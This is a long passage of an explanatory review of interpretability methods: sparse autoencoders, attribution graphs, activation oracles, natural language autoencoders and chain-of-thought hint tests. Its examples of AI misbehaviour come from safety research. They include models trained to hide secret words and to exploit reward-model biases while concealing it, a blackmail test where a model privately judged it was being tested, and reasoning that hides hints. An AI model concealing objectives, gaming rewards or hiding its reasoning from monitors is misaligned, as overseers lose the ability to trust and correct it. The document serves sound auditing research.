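The labels of the random networks' features were accurate. A random network turns the same word into a similar activation each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to that word, and a label naming the word will predict the feature's activation well. But the pattern comes from the text, not from training. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they counted the distinct tokens that activated each feature. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one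 would expect of more abstract concepts, while features in the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens in every layer.

Korznikov and colleagues ran the complementary test, keeping the language model intact and making parts of the autoencoder random. Their strongest version gave each feature a random direction and let it move only slightly during training, keeping its cosine similarity to the starting direction at 0.8 or higher.

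| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in activations reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy at detecting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Success at editing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last measure covers edits such as making the model place Paris in Japan while it still treats French as the city's language.

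Calling the strongest version "random" understates how much it could learn. A direction that must keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that start, which leaves room for a good deal of learning. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the reconstruction score fell to 0.58, and editing scores were about 0.6, compared with more than 0.7 for full training. When they froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of features had labels scoring above 0.7. Training clearly adds something, but the usual metrics are too lenient to show how much. A developer who reports a label score of 0.87 should also report the score for a partly random dictionary.

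### What a dictionary leaves out

An autoencoder can reconstruct most of the variation in a model's activations and still miss most of the features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions active at a time. They made some directions common and others very rare, as in real text. Four autoencoder designs each reconstructed about 71% of the variation. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were common, because a rare direction contributes little to the total error that training minimizes.

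When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while one of the other designs found three of 3,200. The artificial data are simpler than real activations in that each direction appears independently of the rest. The test still shows that the reconstruction score is a poor measure of how many features the dictionary has missed, which is the most worrying gap for someone looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour.

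A feature can also fail to activate on some of the inputs it should cover. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words that start with "l" and another for the word "lion". The autoencoder can reduce its total activation by using only the second feature for "lion", which leaves the "l" feature inactive. Researchers call this *feature absorption*. In one of the dictionaries that Zhang and colleagues examined, the feature for "s" was inactive on 682 tokens that begin with that letter, so a monitor built on that feature would miss all of them. For 306 of these tokens, a feature for the fragment "st" was active instead.

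The features an analyst finds depend on the size of the dictionary. Paulo and Belrose note that a general feature in a small dictionary often splits into several specific ones in a larger dictionary. For example, "dogs" might become separate features for breeds, kennels and dog shows. For almost any concept, a dictionary with tens of thousands of features will also contain some that match it by chance. No size is right for every purpose, and two analysts with different dictionaries can describe the same model in different terms. Free-text descriptions of whole activations avoid the fixed dictionary but have other problems.

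### Extracted features against labelled examples

In 2025, several teams tested whether extracted features worked better than methods that start from a named concept. Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or happy tweets. For each task, they found the features of a Gemma-2-9B autoencoder whose average strength differed most between the two classes, and fitted a linear classifier to them. They compared these classifiers with five standard methods that used the raw activations.

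Their comparison simulated a practitioner who tries every available method and keeps the one that does best on validation data. With plenty of examples, the practitioner picked the extracted features for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on new data fell slightly. The team had expected the features to help when examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. They found no average gain in any of these settings.

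A feature can have a plausible label and a high score yet detect only an English phrase rather than the concept the label describes. One feature, labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms, detected the phrase "living room" in English text with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. On French translations of the same prompts, its score was 0.64, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

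*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) added a test of control. It used 500 concepts from the automatic labels of existing features, and a language model wrote texts with and without each one. The first task was to detect the concept in new texts. The second was to steer a model to work the concept into its answers, for example by mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance and fluency, and the team combined the ratings so that failing on any one gave the answer a low overall score.

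| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Light retraining (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Extracted feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Extracted feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Choosing the feature with labelled examples instead of trusting its label closed most of the gap in detection but made no difference to steering. Much of the weakness in detection therefore came from the labels, as Wu and colleagues partly acknowledge. The probe's results also support the earlier warning about classifier normals, since the probe detected concepts as well as the difference between averages did but was much worse at producing them.

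At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the detector's training data. Linear probes did better than sparse autoencoders and needed little compute. Because of this and parallel work, the team gave its fundamental research on sparse autoencoders lower priority.

### Are extracted features for something else?

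Defenders reply that these comparisons use the wrong task. *Position* (2025), a paper on using sparse autoencoders to discover unknowns, points out that the negative results concern concepts the researchers already knew. A probe trained on labelled examples of a concept should outperform extraction there. Extraction is for finding concepts the researcher doesn't yet know, such as an unsuspected bias in a hiring model or an unknown predictor of disease.

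The reply is sound as far as it goes, and it applies to cases like the lender's branch office. The evidence that extraction is the best tool for discovery is weaker. Kantamneni and colleagues made two discoveries of this kind by reading features. A feature for ungrammatical text often didn't match the labels in a well-known grammar data set, and a vote among three language models then suggested that about a quarter of those labels were wrong. In a collection of human and ChatGPT texts, a feature for punctuation revealed that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. The team later found both flaws with an ordinary classifier on the raw activations. But the features came first, and the team could train the classifier only because both data sets already had labels.

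Features that are active together can also reveal concepts that no single feature represents. Zhang and colleagues combined a feature for forms of "add" with one for verbs related to sorting. Both were active on "add", "insert" and "delete", which programmers would recognise as a family of operations. Other pairs were active together 18 times as often as expected by chance, but the researchers could not identify a shared meaning, so each candidate pair needs checking.

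Work in 2026 has also strengthened the case for using extracted features to control models. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled features with a supervised procedure and came close to LoRA's score on AxBench, well above the earlier 0.165. However, the procedure needs labelled examples, so it loses the advantage of starting without them, and LoRA itself scored well below prompting.

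Anthropic continues to use sparse autoencoders to study how its models behave in safety tests. The practical obstacle is the number of features, since even a short conversation can activate thousands, many of them about syntax. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, averaged the activations over each message before training the autoencoder. They tried this on a reply that wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9. The most active ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest message-level feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles, which is far closer to what an auditor needs to know.

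In these early tests, a language model used the features to pick out the right message from ten. It succeeded 74% of the time with message-level features and 95% with ordinary ones, which often reveal particular words. The same model preferred the message-level features 77% of the time when the task was to describe a message completely.

### Linking features into an account of one output

A list of active features doesn't explain an output, because it doesn't show which of them influenced the answer or how. Munigety's results give a reason not to guess which ones did. Among GPT-2 features that responded to particular names, the most selective ones tended to have the weakest effect on the model's choice of name. When he reworded the prompts, the features still responded, but their effects shrank.

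An *attribution graph* traces how features influence one another on a single prompt. Researchers usually start with a *transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the output of part of a layer from its input. The transcoder's features can then replace that part of the computation. Researchers also hold fixed how the model passes information between tokens on that prompt. One feature's influence on a later one is then the first feature's strength multiplied by a weight, and the total influence on a feature is the sum of the individual influences.

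Take the prompt "Rex wagged his", which the model continues with "tail". Suppose "Rex" contributes 1.5 to a feature labelled "dog" and "wagged" contributes 2.5, so that its strength is 4. The score for "tail" might then break down as

dog 4 × 0.5 = 2.0, possessive 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, unexplained 0.4,

for a total of 3.0. After removing the weakest links, the builders can write: "'Rex' and 'wagged' activated a dog feature, which accounts for two thirds of the score for 'tail'." Anthropic's researchers used this kind of graph to trace how a model adds 36 and 59.

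The unexplained part exists because the transcoder does not reproduce the layer exactly, and it can be large in a real graph. The graph also describes the substitute, so its builders have to test it on the original model. If they switch off the dog feature, the score for "tail" should fall from 3.0 to 1.0. A fall to only 2.7 would mean the model has another route to the answer that the graph does not show.

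Even if the score falls as predicted, the feature's automatic label, "dog", may still be wrong. A quick check is to run "The cat flicked its" through the model. If the same feature is active and again raises the score for "tail", it needs a different label.

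## Translating activations into sentences

An *activation verbaliser* is a language model that takes another model's activation as part of its input and describes it, or answers a question about it, in ordinary sentences that anyone can read. It doesn't need a dictionary of features. But like other language models, it makes mistakes in fluent, detailed prose.

### Asking questions about an activation

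The question-answering kind is called an *activation oracle*. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, make one by lightly retraining a copy of the model they want to study, the *target model*. An analyst then uses it as follows:

1. Run the target model on a prompt and record its activations at one layer, for one token or for many.
2. Write a second prompt for the oracle, with the number of the layer, one placeholder token per recorded activation, and a question such as "Is this statement true?"
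3. Just after the oracle's second layer, add each recorded activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
4. Let the oracle write its answer.

Step 3 uses only the direction of the recorded activation *a* and gives it the length of the oracle's own activation *o*:

*o*′ = *o* + ‖*o*‖ × *a* / ‖*a*‖.

If *o* is (3, 4), its length is 5. If *a* is (0, 20), its direction is (0, 1), and the sum is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). Because *a* is rescaled to the length of *o*, the oracle can accept activations from different layers, or the difference between two activations, without further adjustment.

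The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. In some, it answers a question about a hidden instruction in a conversation, such as what tone the assistant is using. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions made from existing labelled data. In the rest, it predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the ones whose activations were recorded, and these examples can be made from any text. Training an oracle for the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B took ten hours of GPU time.

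Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models trained to withhold information. In one test, each of 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B had learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. In another test, a larger model followed an encoded instruction that it had learned not to reveal. There the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

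They also had an automated auditor investigate six models trained to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. The oracle described how each model's activations differed from those of the original model, and the auditor scored 2 out of 5 on average, the same as with a specialised method that needed tuning for each task. A score of 2 means the auditor identified the subject of the training, such as risky finance. A higher score required noticing that something was wrong with the model. That may not have been possible, because most of these models behaved normally on other subjects.

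In these tests, the answer never appears in the text that the target model reads. In everyday use it often does, and an oracle can then reconstruct the surrounding words from the activation and answer from those, as anyone with the transcript could. Researchers call this *text inversion*. To discourage it, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, wrote training questions about later parts of a model's written reasoning whose answers can't be determined from the earlier text. Together with other changes, this raised the average score on their own tests from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. The improved oracle still frequently invented details, and in many settings the model's written reasoning gave the same insight.

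### Blind spots and confidence

One might expect an oracle to read a suspect model better after training on that model's activations. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found the opposite. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, and then trained oracles on the activations of those copies. With models that had learned only to play the guessing game and give hints, the results were:

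| Oracle's training activations came from | Secret word named |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

The information still reached the oracle, since a probe could read the word from the oracle's own late activations. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the effects of the oracle's training from its middle layers, the right word became more probable again. A likely explanation is that the secret was present throughout training but never helped to answer a training question, so the oracle learned to ignore it. The study covers only one base model and five words, and the effect was smaller for models that had learned to refuse questions about their secret. Every oracle also read those models less well. Still, an oracle's failure to mention a concept is poor evidence that the concept is absent. Where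 possible, auditors should use an oracle trained on a version of the model from before it acquired the suspect behaviour.

Oracles also give wrong answers as confidently as right ones. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared ways to score an oracle's confidence in its answers in the secret-word game, using four oracles and 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. The last column below gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

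| Source of the confidence score | Right answers | Right scored above wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 |
| Oracle's probabilities for 20 listed words | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 |

One oracle wrote "100" on practically every sample. Another gave higher numbers, on average, to its wrong answers.

Listing the candidates helps because most wrong free-text answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password", often taken from the question. When Torrielli and colleagues made the oracle choose from the 20 words instead, it picked the right one in a third to a half of those cases. The oracle had therefore extracted more information from the activation than its free-text answers showed.

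An auditor looking for an unknown goal has no list of candidates, so must rely on agreement between samples. Bauer and colleagues kept an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agreed on it. This raised the share of secret words identified correctly from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left an answer for only 19.4% of cases.

### Descriptions that a second model can decode

Oracles need training questions with known answers, and for most activations nobody knows the answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) instead tested whether a second model could rebuild the activation from its description alone.

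A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) consists of two language models, both copied from the target model. The verbaliser turns an activation *a* into a text, and the *reconstructor* turns the text back into an activation *â*. Training has four steps:

1. Run the target model on a large collection of texts, record activations from a middle-to-late layer, and scale each one to length 1.
2. Cut some of the texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be using at that point to predict the next word. Train the verbaliser to write Claude's summary when given the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation when given the summary. This is the *warm start*.
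3. Have the verbaliser write several descriptions of a new activation, and reward it for those from which the reconstructor gets closest to the original. This is reinforcement learning. A penalty keeps the verbaliser from straying too far from the style it started with.
4. Train the reconstructor on the same descriptions, and repeat steps 3 and 4 with new activations.

Training minimises the *loss*, which is the average of ‖*a* − *â*‖², the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. This loss does not require the text to be true, or even readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalisers came to write garbled text while their reconstructions improved.

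Researchers report the result as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE). It compares the loss with the error from guessing the mean activation *m* every time:

FVE = 1 − (average ‖*a* − *â*‖²) / (average ‖*a* − *m*‖²).

Take two activations, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). Their mean is (0.6, 0), and each lies at a squared distance of 0.8² = 0.64 from it. Suppose the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.6) for the first and (0.96, −0.28) for the second. The squared errors are

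0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 and 0.36² + 0.52² = 0.40,

which average 0.24. The FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.64 = 0.625. Guessing the mean would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1.

The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to 0.6–0.8. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 GPUs. Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

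### What the descriptions have uncovered

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation, the user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions began referring to Russian before the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian after researchers changed the word to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions referred to the language of the reply long before the reply began and almost never to other foreign languages.

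This made Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect a fault in the training data. They found examples in which the prompt was an English translation but the response was still in the original language. Anyone can check these examples without trusting the NLA, so this is the most convincing case they describe.

The researchers also tested whether editing a description could change what a model does. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 writes a second line that ends in "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the line break already mentions a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in that description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference between the two activations, and added it to the model's activation at the line break. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

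The added direction might merely have made the word "mouse" more likely, without touching any plan for the rhyme. A second experiment is less open to this objection. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting direction, the model gave odd numbers more often, although the edit did not mention odd numbers. (The original behaviour is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.)

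Both experiments show that the reconstructor maps certain words to directions that affect the output. They don't show that the rest of the text is accurate. Descriptions of the same poem also quoted an earlier line that did not exist.

Anthropic is mainly interested in using NLAs to find what a model represents but does not write. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 could avoid replacement by blackmailing an engineer. It declined, and in one transcript it never mentioned a test in its reasoning, but the NLA's text included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To measure this systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged it if any token's description referred to an evaluation. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions and more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model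 never wrote that it might be in a test.

The measure also responded to changes in the expected direction. It rose when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards "this is a test" and fell when they pushed the other way. It fell or stayed level when they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. These results support comparisons between conditions, but the percentages mean little because the choice of 50 tokens is arbitrary. On the blackmail test, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than a reading of the model's own words did. A verbaliser is also a capable language model, so it may recognise an exam question from its subject even if the target model did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbaliser could make such inferences.

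The last test was an audit of a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training data included invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in *reward models*, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model then learned to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An automated auditor succeeded if it discovered that the model had learned that these biases were documented.

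Auditors with an NLA could do this without seeing any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. The NLA also raised the success rate of auditors who could search all the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in either case, because they revealed features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias.

The NLA had an advantage because its verbaliser started as a copy of the audited model, so it had also learned about the invented study. It could have named the study from memory once the activation hinted at the subject. That possibility may not matter to an auditor looking for a lead, but it makes the text weaker evidence of what the activation contained. The choice of layer also mattered, as NLAs trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular biases but not reward models.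 Auditors with an NLA did not find significantly more of the model's odd habits.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) later extended the method to compare models. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, they used NLAs to describe how a secret-keeping model's activations differ from those of the original model, and recovered the secret word for most of the secret-keeping models.

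### How many of the claims are true

Researchers can easily check an NLA's claims about the input text because they have the text. When given a passage about Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 NLA named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Such *confabulation*, or fluent, specific statements with no basis, is common. About 64% of this NLA's claims about themes were plausible given the text, compared with 28% for named people, places or works and 24% for details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims stayed about as common throughout training, even as the descriptions became more informative, and that the descriptions became less well written.

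Results are worse for smaller models. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A judge model split each description into claims and compared them with the source text. The text contradicted or did not support 76–93% of the claims. For example, one source text explained that "Jonn Hart" was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the NLA's description gave the person's real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

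Some of the unsupported claims may be guesses about what comes next in the text, so not all of them are necessarily false. Despite their errors, the descriptions alone were enough for another model to pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates 97–99% of the time.

When Lek and colleagues trained three NLAs of their own, unsupported claims became more common as the FVE rose, whereas the rate stayed flat in Anthropic's models. A replication on Qwen2.5-7B found the same trend. The share of plausible claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training.

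In a more drastic experiment from that replication, the researchers asked Claude to write false descriptions for a second NLA's warm start. For example, for a passage about a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft began in Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning as usual.

| Warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
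|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's normal descriptions | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Claude's false descriptions | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. A far larger share of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims were plausible, but its FVE was lower than either of theirs, at 0.61. FVEs are only roughly comparable across target models, but an FVE of 0.7 is evidently a poor guide to how many of the sentences are true.

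### Why a false description can reconstruct well

The reconstructor needs a text that distinguishes one activation from others, and a false text can do that. Suppose a verbaliser writes "Portugal" whenever a passage is about Chile, and "Chile" whenever it is about Portugal. A reconstructor trained on these descriptions learns to swap the countries back, so the FVE is as high as it would be with the right names, but every description misleads a human reader. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves more generally that any consistent relabelling leaves every reconstruction score unchanged if the reconstructor can undo it, so no such score can guarantee that a human reader learns the truth. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the same point in philosophical terms, arguing that a sentence can contain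 enough to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

Private codes of this kind have arisen in small experiments. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained NLAs on artificial stories and market scenes, so that the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor came to rely on some false wording that a reconstructor not trained with that verbaliser could make little use of.

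Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their NLAs by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which makes codes based on phrasing or word order unlikely. These tests can't rule out codes that swap meanings, though, because a French translation of "Portugal" still refers to Portugal.

More of the errors in the released NLAs probably have a simpler cause, which is that the reconstructor needs only the gist of a description. If a passage is about greyhound racing, a description of "a race in 1952 won by a dog called Rex" can lead it to roughly the right activation even if the year and the winner are invented. Dingeto tested this on an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by changing 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, to false alternatives. The reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. The true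 share is probably higher, because in a control the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

Training removes text that doesn't help the reconstructor. In the Qwen replication, the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every description in the warm start, and it disappeared within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. Because the sentence was the same for every activation, it took up space without helping to identify any of them. An invented detail that suits the topic can survive because it still helps to identify the activation.

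Denamganaï tested how well a reader could use an NLA's descriptions to tell true claims about a conversation from false ones. A language model wrote short true accounts of about a hundred conversations, then made eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims. A judge model had to pick out the true account using only the NLA's description. On a scale where 0% means no better than with a description of some other conversation and 100% means perfect, the judge scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. With the transcript, it scored 92–100%. The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation they came from, with scores of 58–74% for Qwen across several ways of reading them.

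Readers could answer all of those questions from the transcript, without an NLA. Denamganaï therefore also tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which the transcript couldn't show. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint.

Descriptions of everyday behaviour also leave out causes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected surprising responses to real prompts and measured which edits changed them. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 when the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". A predictor model then judged whether such an edit would change the behaviour. It was no more accurate with access to an oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder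 than with the transcript alone. The NLA's text usually mentioned both what was edited and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect.

This result is consistent with the successful audits. In those, researchers had trained a secret into the model, so naming the secret was most of the task. In ordinary use, the relevant concepts are often already visible in the transcript, but it is unclear which of them mattered. Reconstructing activations more accurately may not resolve this, since *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found that doing so did not necessarily reproduce the model's behaviour more accurately.

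Changing the reward can reduce confabulation. Lek and colleagues point out that the usual reward gives no credit for some true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, and the description correctly rules out up and down. The reconstructor must still guess one direction. If it guesses left, the squared error is 0 or 4, averaging 2. Without the description, the possible errors are 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2, so the verbaliser gets no reward for a true, informative description.

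Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation together with the description. If the noisy copy could have come from either "right" or "up", a description that identifies the correct one is now rewarded. Compared with the team's standard NLAs, the share of unsupported claims fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma and from 81% to 73% for a third model, Apertus. The descriptions remained about as useful for most prediction tasks, though most of their claims were still unsupported.

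### Working with a verbaliser's text

Because themes are right more often than details, an analyst should read for the theme and ignore names, numbers and quotations until something else supports them. Suppose a chatbot gives unusually technical advice about chest pain, and an analyst has an NLA describe ten consecutive tokens of the reply. Nine descriptions mention medicine, four mention a user with medical training, and one quotes a "Dr Patel" who appears nowhere in the conversation. The analyst can safely accept the medical theme, though it is obvious from the transcript, and disregard "Dr Patel". The user's medical training is worth investigating because the conversation never states it and it could explain the technical tone.

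The analyst should also *check whether a claim recurs across tokens*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the claims about the last token of a text with those about the nine tokens before it, and found that recurring claims were more likely to be true. A recurring claim can still be false, since the same verbaliser wrote all ten descriptions and may make the same mistake each time. The analyst can also delete a claim and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. Deleting a true claim does more damage on average, but the effect is too noisy to show whether any one claim is true.

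The last step is to *confirm the claim by another method* before reporting it as a reason. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this when Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that they had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this. It showed features for "ends in 91" on the original problem and a stronger influence from the early answer than from the tool's output.

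For the chatbot, the analyst could add to the prompt that the user has no medical training, and run it again. Simpler advice would show that the model can adjust to what it is told about the user, but it might do so even if it had never assumed the user was a doctor. A more direct test is to use labelled conversations to find the direction for "the user is a doctor", remove it from the activations in the original conversation, and see whether the technical tone disappears.

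## Asking a language model for its reasons

The easiest way to get an explanation from a language model is to ask for one. This requires no access to activations and no second model to interpret them. But a model can describe its method clearly and sensibly and still be wrong about what it did, even for simple arithmetic.

### 36 + 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

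An attribution graph of the calculation showed a different method with two parallel pathways. One estimated the size of the sum, using features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 to activate a feature for sums near 92. The other found the last digit, much as a person remembers a times table. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activated one for sums ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

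The model's account is partly right, since it did combine the 6 and the 9, but the carrying it describes comes from the method that schools teach. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that training shaped the model's adding pathways directly, by correcting wrong predictions, while the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations of how they add in its training text. This single case shows that a model can misdescribe its method, but not how often this happens. The researchers say their graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try.

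The model composed that reply after giving its answer, so the reply cannot have influenced the answer. A *chain of thought* can influence the answer because the model writes it first. A language model produces one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If a model works out the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 cm and 12 cm, it may first write that the long side is 13 cm and then use that number to get 30 cm. *Reasoning models* are language models that developers have trained to write long chains of thought, usually in a *reasoning trace* separate from the final answer.

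A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it can help cause the answer, but it can also be a rationale for an answer the model would have given anyway.

### People misreport their reasons too

Psychologists encountered this problem in people long before language models existed. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes a study in which people chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked directly.

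Nisbett and Wilson argued that people who explain a choice often don't observe its cause and instead rely on a general theory of what makes people choose things. One piece of evidence was that people who had only heard a description of an experiment tended to give the same reasons as the participants. On this view, people's reports are correct when the real cause is also an obvious and plausible one.

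Claude's account of its arithmetic fits this pattern, since it gave the standard theory of how one adds. But models differ from people, and *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons to hold them to a stricter standard. In critical fields, others can check a person's account against documents and other evidence. Training can push a model, even by accident, to keep an objective out of its written reasoning, and people don't normally undergo training that separates what they think from what they say. And researchers may inspect a model's activations, while nobody may inspect a witness's thoughts at will.

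Researchers can also rerun a model on the same question with one detail changed, and the model will not remember the first attempt. Given the psychology, it would therefore be unsurprising for a model to give false reasons, but experiments on the models are needed to measure how often this happens.

### The hint test

The stockings study worked because the experimenters knew of a cause that the participants didn't report. The most common test of a chain of thought uses the same idea:

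1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Have a judge, usually another language model, read the reasoning in those cases and count how often it admits that the hint played a part.

If a model changes its answer on 50 of 200 questions and acknowledges the hint in 15 of those, it scores 15/50, or 30%. The other 150 questions don't count because the hint had no influence for the model to report.

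Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team arranged the options in a prompt so that the right answer always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but their written reasoning never mentioned it. When the pattern led to a wrong answer, the models still produced detailed justifications for that answer.

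Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that reasoning models admit to using hints significantly more often than ordinary models. According to figures Barez and colleagues cite from that paper, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3. Later in 2025, Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint and reported lower rates for reasoning models, about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

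*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six similar kinds of hint. One kind of hint moved the wrong answer to the top of the list and rarely changed the model's answer. The other five were sentences or tags added to the prompt, and they changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about a third of the runs. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases.

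| What the hint claimed | Switched answers | Hint admitted |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's data tags contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

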